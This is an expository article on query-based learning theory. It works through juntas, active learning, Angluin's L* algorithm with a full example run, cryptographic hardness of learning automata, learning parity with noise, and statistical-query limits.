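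Without such restrictions, the best running time given in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) is about n^(0.6k) steps when all settings are equally likely. When the examples can come from any distribution, Servedio reports no method faster than brute force, which takes about n^k steps. With membership queries, the running time is polynomial in n and 2^k.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives strong evidence for this gap. LWE, or "learning with errors", is the problem of telling slightly inaccurate linear equations with a common secret solution from random ones, and much of modern cryptography relies on its difficulty. If solving it takes exponential time, then no polynomial-time method can learn every rule that depends on log₂ n variables from random examples, or even do noticeably better than guessing on all of them.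 A learner with membership queries can learn these rules in polynomial time, because 2^k equals n when k = log₂ n. Vardi's result allows examples from any distribution, so it leaves open the case where all settings are equally likely.

A learner can also get round the difficulty without asking questions if its examples come from a random walk, where each example differs from the one before in at most one randomly chosen switch. If the lamp changes, the switch that moved must be relevant. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* notes, citing work by Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, that juntas are easy to learn from this kind of data.

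However, no source of single examples can avoid the 2^k. A rule that depends on 30 switches can treat each of their billion or so combinations differently. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) points out that after asking fewer than half as many questions as there are combinations, a learner knows nothing about at least half of the rule's outputs. As with the marked string, the lamp might light for just one combination. Bshouty and Costa use this to show that a learner that chooses no settings at random needs at least about 2^k log n questions. An adversary can keep answering that the lamp is off until the learner has tried every combination of positions for every set of k switches.

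### Choosing from a pool of items

In practice, a learner often can't make up its own items, such as the simulated X-rays in Angluin's example. But a hospital may have thousands of real X-rays that a doctor could label. In the usual form of active learning, the learner receives a pool of unlabelled items and chooses which labels to ask for. Ben did this with 459 positions and needed only nine labels. The number of labels a learner needs is called its label complexity.

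A common strategy is to ask about the item on which the remaining candidates are most evenly divided. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that, if all candidates are equally likely, this strategy needs on average at most about 4 ln |C| times as many labels as the best possible strategy. This bound is reassuring when the best strategy needs few labels, but for some simple classes even the best strategy needs a great many.

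Suppose a million points are evenly spaced around a circle, and an unknown straight line separates the points in the target from the rest. The line may cut off only one point, which could be any of them. A learner that can ask only about these points faces the marked-string problem again and may need 999,999 questions.

The difficulty comes from lines that divide the points very unevenly. If the learner knows that each side has at least a tenth of the points, it can start by asking about ten evenly spaced points, which are sure to include some from both sides. It then knows roughly where the line crosses the circle and can find each of the two crossings exactly with 17 more questions, for a total of 44.

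A learner that can ask about any point in the plane doesn't need this assumption. It can draw a second circle with the same centre and twice the radius. A line that cuts off a single point of the inner circle cuts off about a third of the outer one, so at least one of four evenly spaced points on the outer circle lies beyond the line. The learner can then find the end of the cut-off arc by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. About 25 questions are enough to identify the point on the inner circle.

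Wang and Dughmi prove that the difference holds for half-planes in general. The number of labels needed grows with log(1/ε) when the learner can ask about any point, but with 1/ε when it can ask only about points in a pool. Intervals on a line are hard in both settings, because a very short interval doesn't affect the label of any point outside it.

Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang found in 2015 that how easily a class can be learned from a pool depends on its star number. This is the size of the largest collection of items for which, starting from one member of the class, switching to another member can change the label of any one item without changing the others. For cut-offs it is 2, because only the positions on either side of the cut-off can change on their own. For half-planes it is infinite, because a half-plane can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, however many points there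 are. As Wang and Dughmi explain, the worst-case number of labels for an infinite class grows with log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it isn't. For decision trees, which classify an item through a series of tests, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) identifies assumptions under which few labels are enough, and shows that the guarantee fails without them.

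### Valiant's original model

Valiant's 1984 paper allowed membership queries and set a stricter standard of success than modern PAC learning. The learner's random examples are all positive. Its hypothesis may miss a small fraction ε of the positive examples, but it must not include anything outside the target. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) works out which classes are learnable in this way, counting examples and questions but putting no limit on computing time.

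Their answer uses an idea called adaptive query compression. Suppose a learner in Ann's game has a list of 5,000 numbers that are all in the target, and the largest is 812,406. If it asks whether 812,406 is in the target and hears "yes", every candidate that fits this answer contains all 5,000 numbers. The learner could throw away the list and keep only the question and its answer.

For other classes, the learner may need a longer series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. Whatever the answers are, every candidate that fits them must contain the whole list. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a class of sets of binary strings is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every possible list of positive examples has such a series whose length is polynomial in the length of the strings.

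A short series of questions is enough if the learner outputs only the items that belong to every remaining candidate. The target is one of those candidates, so the output contains nothing outside the target. There are also relatively few possible outputs, because there are relatively few short series of questions and answers. An output that covers a large random sample of positive examples will therefore probably cover most future ones too. Conversely, Hanneke and colleagues show how to build a short series from any successful learner. They run the learner on examples drawn from the list, keep the questions that account for part of the list, and repeat on the rest.

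Some classes that are easy for PAC learning fail this test. Suppose the target contains either every binary string of length n or every string but one. A PAC learner can guess "every string" unless it sees a negative example. In Valiant's model that guess is unsafe because it might include the missing string, which could be any string the learner hasn't seen or asked about. If the positive examples are spread evenly over the strings, a learner with polynomially many examples and questions can safely include only a tiny fraction of the strings.

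Half-planes are harder to learn without questions. Suppose the positive examples lie on a circle and the learner can't ask anything. It can safely output only the polygon with those examples as its corners, because for any point outside the polygon, some half-plane contains the polygon but not that point. The polygon touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses almost all future examples.

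With membership queries, the learner can extend the two sides that meet at one corner of the polygon and add a third line to form a triangle around the whole polygon. It then asks whether the triangle's three corners are in the target. If they are, the whole triangle is too, because a half-plane that contains three points also contains the triangle between them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this works for at least one corner of the polygon, so the learner can try each in turn. The triangle usually covers more of the circle than the polygon does, and with enough examples it will probably miss very little.

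They extend the method to any number of dimensions, although their algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time. It depends on asking about points far from the examples. If the only items the learner can ask about are the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which are also the only possible examples, the same kind of rule is no longer learnable in Valiant's model. A flat boundary can cut off any single corner of the cube, so the learner again faces the problem of one missing item.

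## Learning a finite automaton by asking

Unlike half-planes and switch panels, a finite automaton has a hidden memory that affects which strings it accepts, and the learner has to work out what that memory stores. An automaton is like a sealed box with a reset button, two buttons marked 0 and 1, and a lamp. The box is always in one of finitely many states. Each press of 0 or 1 moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the button, and the lamp is on in some states and off in others. The target is the set of strings that leave the lamp on when typed in after a reset.

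In 1987 Dana Angluin published L* ("L-star"), an algorithm that identifies any such machine exactly. It needs what Angluin calls a minimally adequate teacher, one who answers both membership queries and equivalence queries. To make a membership query about 011, the learner resets the box, presses 0, 1 and 1, and looks at the lamp. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine.

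### When two strings lead to the same state

The learner can't see the automaton's states, but it can find out that two strings lead to different ones. Suppose the target is the set of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, where zero counts as even. Neither 0 nor 1 is in the target. If the learner adds a 0 to the end of each, it gets 00, which is in the target, and 10, which isn't. The strings 0 and 1 must therefore lead to different states, because the extra 0 would have had the same effect from the same state.

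A prefix is the beginning of a string, and a suffix is the rest. A suffix separates two prefixes if appending it to each gives one string in the target and one outside it. If two prefixes lead to the same state, no suffix separates them, because the machine behaves identically from then on.

Conversely, prefixes that no suffix separates lead to the same state in the smallest machine that accepts the target. Suppose no suffix separates the prefixes u and v. Then none separates u0 and v0, because adding w to those is the same as adding 0w to u and v. The same goes for u1 and v1. Each button therefore leads from one group of inseparable prefixes to a single group, so we can build a machine with one state per group. No machine can have fewer states, because prefixes from different groups need different states. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and Fisman (2018) explains in *Inferring Regular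 Languages and ω-Languages* how L* and its descendants build on it.

The theorem also shows which languages no finite automaton can accept. One is the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Appending 111 to 000 gives a string in this language, but appending 111 to any other run of 0s does not. The same reasoning applies to runs of every length, so each run needs its own state, and a finite automaton cannot have infinitely many states.

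### The observation table

The learner can't try every suffix, but a finite list is enough because a machine with finitely many states has only finitely many groups of prefixes to separate. L* builds such a list as it runs.

The learner keeps the answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the target. The prefixes in the upper part of the table stand for states. The lower part contains every string formed by adding one symbol to the end of one of those prefixes, except strings already in the upper part. At the start, the upper part contains only the empty string, written λ, which is also the only suffix.

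Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, sets out the algorithm in its original form:

1. The learner fills in the table with membership queries.
2. It checks that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row is identical to some upper row. If a lower row isn't, its prefix leads to a state that the upper part doesn't yet include. The learner moves that prefix to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
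3. It checks that the table is consistent, meaning that if two upper prefixes have identical rows, they still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to both. If u and v have identical rows but the suffix e separates u0 from v0, then 0e separates u from v. The learner adds 0e as a new column.
4. Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner builds a hypothesis. Each distinct upper row is a state, and the row for λ is the starting state. A state is accepting if its entry in the λ column is "yes". From the state for u, the symbol 0 leads to the state whose row matches that of u0.
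5. The learner proposes this machine in an equivalence query. If the teacher gives a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part and returns to step 1.

### A complete run

Aparanji's *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets* uses the language of strings with an even number of each symbol as a teaching example, and the run below uses the same two counterexamples. The learner begins with three membership queries.

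| Prefix | Part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | yes |
| 0 | lower | no |
| 1 | lower | no |

The table isn't closed, because no upper row matches the row for 0. The learner moves 0 to the upper part and asks about 00 and 01.

| Prefix | Part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | yes |
| 0 | upper | no |
| 1 | lower | no |
| 00 | lower | yes |
| 01 | lower | no |

The table is now closed and consistent, so the learner proposes a machine with two states. In this machine, the lamp starts on, and either button turns it off. When it is off, 0 turns it on and 1 leaves it off. The teacher replies with the counterexample 11, which is in the target but which the machine rejects.

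The learner adds 1 and 11 to the upper part and asks about 10, 11, 110 and 111. The prefixes 0 and 1 both have the row "no", but 00 is in the target and 10 isn't, so the table is inconsistent. The learner adds the suffix 0 as a column, which takes five more queries. The λ column in the next table shows the entries the learner had before this step.

| Prefix | Part | λ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | yes | no |
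| 0 | upper | no | yes |
| 1 | upper | no | no |
| 11 | upper | yes | no |
| 00 | lower | yes | no |
| 01 | lower | no | no |
| 10 | lower | no | no |
| 110 | lower | no | yes |
| 111 | lower | no | no |

After 14 membership queries, the table is closed and consistent and has three distinct upper rows, so the learner proposes a machine with three states. The teacher replies with 011, which this machine accepts although the string contains only one 0.

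The learner already has 0 in the upper part, so it adds 01 and 011, which takes six more queries. Now 1 and 01 have identical rows, but appending 1 to each gives 11, which is in the target, and 011, which isn't. The learner adds the suffix 1 as a column and asks seven more queries. Again, the table without its last column is the one the learner had before this step.

| Prefix | Part | λ | 0 | 1 |
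|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | yes | no | no |
| 0 | upper | no | yes | no |
| 1 | upper | no | no | yes |
| 11 | upper | yes | no | no |
| 01 | upper | no | no | no |
| 011 | upper | no | yes | no |
| 00 | lower | yes | no | no |
| 10 | lower | no | no | no |
| 110 | lower | no | yes | no |
| 111 | lower | no | no | yes |
| 010 | lower | no | no | yes |
| 0110 | lower | yes | no | no |
| 0111 | lower | no | no | no |

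The upper part has four distinct rows, and the table is closed and consistent. The learner proposes the machine below, and the teacher confirms that it is right.

| State | Numbers of 0s and 1s so far | After 0 | After 1 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | both even | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0 | odd 0s, even 1s | λ | 01 | off |
| 1 | even 0s, odd 1s | 01 | λ | off |
| 01 | both odd | 1 | 0 | off |

The run took 27 membership queries and three equivalence queries. Nobody told the learner that the rule was about odd and even numbers.

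### Why the procedure ends, and how many questions it takes

Suppose the smallest machine for the target has n states. Prefixes that lead to the same state have identical rows whatever the columns are, so the table has at most n distinct rows. Each time the learner repairs a table that isn't closed or isn't consistent, the table gains at least one distinct upper row.

A counterexample also leads to at least one new row. A closed and consistent table with r distinct upper rows fits only one machine with r states or fewer, and the learner proposes that machine. The counterexample rules it out, so the next proposal must have more states. The learner therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals before it reaches the target.

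The number of membership queries also depends on the number of symbols k and the length m of the longest counterexample. The table has at most n columns and at most n + m(n − 1) upper rows, each with up to k extensions. Easwaran's bound on the number of entries is therefore

(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n,

which grows in proportion to kmn². With four states, two symbols and counterexamples of at most three symbols, the bound is 156, well above the 27 queries in the example. The running time is also polynomial in these quantities. A teacher can slow the learner down with needlessly long counterexamples, but there is always one with fewer than 2n symbols.

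Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to use long counterexamples with fewer queries. The learner looks for one useful suffix of the counterexample instead of adding every prefix to the table. Consider the counterexample 11 to the two-state machine. After reading the first 1, that machine is in the state that the prefix 0 represents. Replacing the first 1 with 0 gives 01, which is outside the target, although 11 is inside. The suffix 1 therefore separates the prefixes 1 and 0, which the hypothesis had treated as equivalent.

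For a longer counterexample, of length m, the learner can replace longer and longer prefixes in this way. A membership query gives the target's answer for the counterexample when nothing is replaced and the hypothesis's opposite answer when everything is replaced, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Binary search finds such a point with about log₂ m queries. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives a short proof that this always produces a new state.

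With 11 and 010 as the counterexamples, this version finds the four-state machine with 19 membership queries instead of 27. Searching a counterexample with a million symbols takes only about 20 extra queries, where the original algorithm might add a million rows. The total number of membership queries grows in proportion to kn² + n log m. According to Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples*, the best algorithms of the last thirty years all have this worst-case bound.

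### Why the learner needs both kinds of question

A learner limited to membership queries may face a machine that works like a combination lock, whose lamp comes on only after one particular sequence of 20 digits, each 0 or 1. Such a machine needs only 22 states, 21 to count the correct digits read so far and one that it enters after any wrong or extra digit and never leaves. The answer to every query except the combination is "no". To be sure of telling this machine from one that accepts nothing, the learner may have to try all 1,048,576 combinations, as in the search for a marked string. *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (Angluin, 1981) showed that learning from membership queries alone can require exponentially many questions for this reason.

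The learner can find the lock's combination with one equivalence query. A finite automaton can recognize the empty language, so the learner can propose that language, and the counterexample must be the combination.

Schapire and Tsang (2003), in *COS 511*, show that a learner can also do without equivalence queries and use only membership queries if it starts with a list of suffixes that separates every pair of states. In the example with even numbers, the suffixes λ, 0 and 1 do this, and 19 membership queries then reveal the whole machine. Someone who already knew the machine could write down those 19 strings and their labels in advance. For the lock, however, a list that separates every pair of states has to contain the combination, because no other suffix separates the starting state from the state for strings that have gone wrong.

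Some machines have states that are easier to find. In a permutation automaton, a given button never takes two different states to the same state. The machine for even numbers is one example, and random button presses soon reach all its states. Easwaran describes a method by Rivest and Schapire that needs no counterexamples to identify permutation automata with high probability. The learner still needs to know an upper limit on the number of states, because any finite set of answers also fits some larger machine.

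Equivalence queries alone aren't enough for a polynomial-time learner either, as Angluin proved in 1990. To see why, consider strings made up of 100 blocks, each with two halves of 100 digits. Each target has one chosen position per block, and accepts a string if the two halves of every block have the same digit at that block's chosen position. There are 100¹⁰⁰ such targets, and each needs only about 30,000 states. If the learner proposes a machine with up to three million states, an adversary can choose a counterexample that rules out almost none of them:

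1. Every target accepts all strings in which the two halves of each block are identical. If the proposed machine rejects one of these strings, the adversary gives it as the counterexample, which rules out no targets.
2. If the machine accepts all of them, it still has too few states to remember the first half of a block exactly. There must be two half-blocks x and y that differ in more than 25 positions but leave the machine in the same state. The machine then treats the block xy just like the block yy. The adversary does this in every block to build a string that the machine accepts, and replies that the target rejects it. This rules out only the targets whose chosen positions all miss the differences, which are fewer than one in ten trillion.

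A learner that proposes machines of this size may therefore need more than ten trillion proposals. With membership queries, the learner can start with a string whose blocks all have identical halves and change 50 digits in the first half of one block. If the target still accepts the string, the chosen position is among the other 50. The learner can find the position in one block with seven questions, so 700 are enough for the whole string.

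Angluin's result depends on letting the adversary choose the counterexample. Fisman notes that a polynomial-time learner can succeed with equivalence queries alone if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in a fixed dictionary order.

### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

If the teacher can't answer equivalence queries, the learner can use Angluin's random tests instead. It uses any string the hypothesis gets wrong as the counterexample, and stops if it finds none.

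Since the learner may make several proposals, it needs more tests each time to keep the total risk of stopping too early below δ. For the i-th proposal, it is enough to use

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random strings, rounded up, where ε is the permitted error. The chance of accepting a hypothesis with a larger error at the i-th proposal is then at most δ/2ⁱ, and these chances add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 1%, the first three proposals need 530, 600 and 669 tests.

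The learner now gets the PAC guarantee rather than exact identification of the target, and that guarantee covers only strings from the same source as the tests. If every sequence of 20 digits is equally likely, a machine that accepts nothing will almost certainly pass all 530 tests, and the learner still won't be able to open the lock. If the tests come from a record of what the lock's owner types in, the combination will soon appear.

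Random strings can't replace the membership queries as well, because learning automata from random labelled examples alone is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### How realistic is the teacher?

In many applications of L*, the teacher is hardware or software whose behaviour engineers want to understand. Fisman mentions bank cards, network protocols and old computer programs. Membership queries are simple because engineers can enter a sequence of inputs and record the output. In place of equivalence queries, they compare the proposed machine with the real system on a set of test sequences. No finite set of tests can prove that the two always agree unless the engineers know a limit on the number of states. In some verification problems, though, a program called a model checker can check the proposed machine and return a counterexample.

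A real system may also lack a reset button. Rivest and Schapire's solution, as Easwaran explains, is a homing sequence, a series of inputs after which the outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. For the machine with even numbers, 01 is a homing sequence. The learner looks at the lamp before pressing anything and after each press:

| State before | Lamp readings | State after |
|---|---|---|
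| λ | on, off, off | 01 |
| 0 | off, on, off | 1 |
| 1 | off, off, off | 0 |
| 01 | off, off, on | λ |

The learner can't control which state it ends up in, so it runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of readings. If it starts without a homing sequence, it can work one out along the way. The method assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, since otherwise a single press could trap it in one part of the machine.

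Some systems give more information than a yes or no. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) study parsers, the parts of programs that check whether an input has the right format. Many parsers also report whether adding symbols to the end of an invalid input could make it valid. With such answers, the learner could find all 20 digits of the combination lock in 20 questions. It could ask whether 0 is a possible beginning, conclude that the first digit is 1 if it isn't, and repeat this for each remaining digit.

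Fernando and colleagues prove that their version of L* needs fewer queries than the original whenever some strings can't be extended to valid ones. In their experiments, it also learned a range of practical languages accurately without equivalence queries or initial labelled examples. Knowing whether a string can be extended to a valid one doesn't help with the language of even numbers, because every string can be.

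Other teachers can't answer every question. Leucker's *Learning meets Verification* describes a version of L* for an "inexperienced" teacher who sometimes replies "don't know". These replies leave gaps in the learner's table, which make it unclear which rows match. A row with "yes" and "don't know" could match either "yes, yes" or "yes, no", which don't match each other. The learner has to choose how to fill the gaps, and finding the smallest machine that fits the answers is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

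Sometimes the teacher doesn't know because there are several right answers. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) give an example in which two tokens start at opposite ends of a track with an even number of squares. At each step, both move one square in opposite directions. To prove that they never land on the same square, it is enough to find a set of arrangements that includes all the starting ones, excludes those from which the tokens would collide, and includes every arrangement that can follow from one in the set. One such set contains every arrangement with an even number of squares between the tokens, since they could collide only from a gap of one square.

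More than one set may work, so the teacher can't always say whether a particular arrangement belongs. But it can say that if one arrangement is in the set, the arrangement that follows from it must be too. Stan and colleagues combine these if–then facts with the missing table entries in a single logical problem, and use a standard solver to look for values for those entries. The resulting machine may not be the smallest, but any machine that meets the conditions is good enough for this purpose.

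Wrong answers are a problem for the original L* because it treats every answer as certain. If a teacher gets each question wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 27 answers in the example are right is about 6%. If the errors are independent, the learner can ask each question nine times and take the majority answer, which raises the chance to about 98%.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the teacher makes the same mistake every time. When a language model answers the questions, taking several replies can average out random variation but not a consistent mistake. Even one such mistake can make the target much more complicated. Suppose the language contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. If the teacher always says that 1100 is outside it but answers every other question correctly, the smallest machine that fits the answers has nine states instead of four.

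## Why random examples can hide a rule that questions expose

Suppose a learner knows that its target is an automaton with 100 states that reads 0s and 1s. There are about 10⁴³⁰ such automata. The PAC learning bound for random examples shows that, with about 100,000 labelled strings, there is a 99% probability that every automaton that fits all of the strings is at least 99% accurate. The examples therefore contain enough information, but the learner can't check 10⁴³⁰ automata one by one. L* learns such automata in polynomial time by asking questions. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that always succeeds with random examples alone.

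### Fitting the examples and predicting new ones

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of labelled strings is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for this would prove that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that accepting a larger automaton doesn't help much. If the smallest one has s states, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always finds one that fits with at most s² states, or s³, or any other fixed power of s.

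These theorems leave open whether automata are hard to learn, because a PAC learner only has to predict labels accurately and doesn't have to express its hypothesis as an automaton. Servedio describes a case where this freedom makes a hard learning problem easy. A lamp is lit whenever at least one of three conditions holds, and each condition requires certain switches to be on and others to be off. Theorists call this kind of rule a three-term DNF formula.

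Finding three conditions that fit the data can be as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. That problem is NP-complete. The translation uses one switch for each point:

1. For each point, the data include a setting where only that point's switch is off, and the lamp is lit.
2. For each line, the data include a setting where only the switches of its two endpoints are off, and the lamp is dark.
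3. If a colouring exists, three conditions fit the data. The condition for red requires every switch to be on except those of the red points, and the other two colours work the same way. Conversely, any three conditions that fit the data give a colouring.

But a learner can describe the same rule in another form. The lamp is lit exactly when every requirement of the form "a, b or c" holds, where a, b and c each come from a different one of the three conditions. With 100 switches, there are at most eight million possible requirements of this form. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each one that some lit setting violates. The remaining list fits the data, and the learner never has to find the three conditions.

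To show that automata are hard to learn, a theorem has to rule out every kind of hypothesis that a computer could evaluate quickly.

### How an efficient learner would break a cipher

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found such a theorem in the late 1980s, using public-key cryptography. In a public-key cipher, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the key for decrypting them secret. Servedio explains the argument with a version of the RSA cipher. Alice chooses two prime numbers p and q, both of which leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes their product N. Anyone can encrypt a message x by computing

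y = x³ mod N,

which is the remainder when x³ is divided by N. Alice decrypts it by computing

x = yᵈ mod N, where d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3.

With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is 27. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. Alice raises 13 to the power 27, takes the remainder again, and gets 7 back.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper, Eve, has an efficient program for learning from random examples. She doesn't know p and q, which in practice have hundreds of digits each, but she can do the following:

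1. She picks random messages and encrypts them with Alice's published method. She might find that 2 becomes 8, 3 becomes 27 and 7 becomes 13.
2. She reads these pairs backwards, as examples of decryption: 8 gives 2, 27 gives 3 and 13 gives 7. Cubing only rearranges the possible messages, so her examples look just like random messages that other people send to Alice.
3. She runs the learning program once for each binary digit of the message, because it needs yes-or-no labels.
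4. She combines the resulting hypotheses and uses them to decrypt most new messages.

Cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time method can decrypt more than a tiny fraction of random messages without knowing p and q. If they are right, no polynomial-time program can learn the decryption rule, whatever form its hypotheses take. Eve's only obstacle is computation. She already has enough information to determine the rule, because N has only one pair of prime factors and they determine d.

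Decryption with a large d takes a long chain of multiplications, which is too complicated for a small automaton, so Kearns and Valiant moved part of the work into the examples. Instead of y alone, each example lists the remainders of y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on. For y = 13, the list is 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, Alice can decrypt by multiplying the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers and taking the remainder, which is again 7. Eve can work out these lists too, so learning from them must be just as hard. But the rule is now much simpler. It only multiplies a secret selection of the numbers, which a Boolean formula of polynomial size, built from "and", "or" and "not", can do.

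An automaton reads its input only once and has little memory. A reduction by Pitt and Warmuth works around these limits by repeating the input many times. A machine can evaluate a formula by looking up one digit at a time and storing very little between lookups, so the automaton can use each copy of the input for one lookup. It needs only polynomially many copies and states. A polynomial-time learner for automata could therefore decrypt Alice's messages.

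This argument doesn't apply to a learner that can ask questions. Suppose the target rule multiplies its secret selection of numbers even when the list is fake. The learner can ask about the list 1, 1, 1, 2, 1. The result is 2 if the fourth number is in the selection and 1 if it isn't. Five such questions reveal that d is 27, and about 2,048 are enough for a key with 2,048 binary digits. Random examples never include such a list, because they contain only genuine lists, in which each number is the square of the one before. Eve can't use this learner to break the cipher, because she can't answer its questions.

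### A simple rule with some wrong labels

Wrong labels can hide a much simpler rule. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. Theorists call this kind of rule a parity function. We can write the secret group as 100 bits, with a 1 for each switch in the group.

If all the labels are right, random examples are enough to learn the rule quickly. Each example is a linear equation with the 100 secret bits as unknowns, and 107 examples determine all 100 bits with 99% probability. A computer can solve the equations by elimination in about a million steps.

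Now suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A reliable label gives the learner at most one bit of information, but a label with this error rate gives at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The learner therefore needs at least 100/0.53, or roughly 190, examples to identify the secret. With about 270, it has a 99% chance of finding the secret by checking every possibility against the labels, because the right one disagrees with about 27 labels and a wrong one typically disagrees with about 135. But this search is impractical because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to check.

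Elimination no longer works, because adding equations together also combines their errors. The sum of k labels is right with probability

½(1 + 0.8ᵏ).

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of two labels is correct 82% of the time, the sum of ten 55% and the sum of fifty 50.0007%. Gaussian elimination typically adds together about fifty equations to find each secret bit, so the result is practically a coin toss.

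The learner could instead pick 100 examples from a large supply, hope that all their labels are right, solve the equations and test the answer on other examples. This works about once in 38,000 attempts, so a computer that carries out a billion steps a second would need less than a minute. A 100-bit secret with this error rate is therefore not safe in practice. But each additional 100 bits multiplies the number of attempts by 38,000, and a 1,000-bit secret would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

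Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method whose running time grows more slowly. It adds two equations only if they agree on a whole block of switches, so that the block cancels at once. If the learner divides 100 switches into five blocks of 20, it can cancel four blocks in four rounds. Each resulting equation combines 16 labels instead of 50 and is right about 51.4% of the time. The learner can then try all of the roughly one million possibilities for the remaining 20 bits. However, it needs millions of examples to find enough matching pairs. For a secret of n bits, the running time is about 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Servedio reports that this is the best known running time for a fixed error rate, and it is still far from polynomial.

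### Finding the secret with about 9,000 questions

A learner that can choose the settings has a much easier time. To find out whether switch 1 is in the secret group, it picks a random setting and looks at the lamp, then flips only switch 1 and looks again. Without errors, the lamp changes if and only if the switch is in the group. With errors, the comparison is still right if both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

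0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The learner repeats this with new random settings and takes the majority result. By a standard inequality, the chance that the majority of 45 comparisons is wrong is at most

e^(−2 × 45 × 0.32²) ≈ 0.0001.

For all 100 switches, this takes 100 × 45 × 2 = 9,000 questions, and the risk of any mistake is at most 1%. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of switches.

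If errors were independent each time a question was asked, the learner could turn on one switch at a time and repeat the question, which would take only 29 questions per switch. The pairs also work when repeating a setting always gives the same wrong answer, because every pair uses new settings.

An adversary who can choose which 10% of settings get wrong answers can mislead the learner in at most 20% of the pairs, so the majority is still right. But an adversary who controls 25% of the settings could mislead the learner in half the pairs for some switch. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a stronger method in 1989, which works as long as clearly more than half of all settings get the right answer. If 40% of the answers are wrong, several secrets may fit the answers equally well, so the method returns a short list of candidates.

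Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned this into a learning algorithm that builds the candidates one bit at a time. For each possible beginning of the secret, it uses pairs of questions to estimate the total match between the answers and all the secrets that begin that way, and drops the beginning if the total is too low. A secret's match is its squared correlation with the answers, and the matches of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible secrets add up to 1. A secret that agrees with 60% of the answers has a correlation of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its match is 0.04. At most 25 beginnings of any given length can have a total that high, so the list stays short.

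### Learners that use only averages

Kearns also proved a limit on learning parity functions that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to learners that use statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a property of labelled examples and receives the approximate fraction of examples that have it. The learner can't ask about a particular item, as it could with a membership query.

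When all settings are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the settings. If the reported fractions may be off by one percentage point, each answer can rule out at most 2,500 of the 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions on 100 switches, so the learner may need more than 10²⁶ queries. But if the labels are right, Gaussian elimination solves the same problem in a fraction of a second, because it uses individual examples. A problem that is hard to solve with statistical queries can therefore still be easy to solve from random examples.

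These results apply to small automata too. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, 2025) note that an automaton with 2N + 1 states can compute any parity function on strings of length N. They also mention work showing that statistical queries and stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, are equally powerful if each training step averages over many examples or uses imprecise numbers.

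Giapitzakis and colleagues' own theorem concerns semiautomata, which have no lamp. The learner sees which state the machine starts and ends in. We can picture the machine as ten cups with a ball under one of them. Each symbol names two cups and either swaps them or does nothing, and the learner has to find out which symbols swap cups. The researchers toss a coin for each symbol to decide whether it swaps, and show that after about 300 random symbols, two machines built this way will almost always be nearly unrelated. The two leave the ball in the same place one time in ten, as chance alone would, to within one in 3.6 million. A learner limited to statistical queries therefore needs either more than polynomially many queries or extraordinarily precise answers.

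A learner that could choose which words to ask about would need only one question per symbol. It could put the ball under one of the two cups the symbol names and see whether the ball moves.

### Questions about settings that random examples leave out

Suppose a lamp is lit whenever all the switches in at least one of several secret groups are on. This rule is a monotone DNF formula. It is monotone because turning a switch on never turns the lamp off. A learner with membership queries starts with a setting where the lamp is lit and turns the switches off one at a time, turning each back on if the lamp goes out. The switches that stay on form one of the secret groups. With 100 switches, this takes at most 100 questions per group. The learner then uses random examples to look for a lit setting in which no known group is fully on, and repeats the process from that setting.

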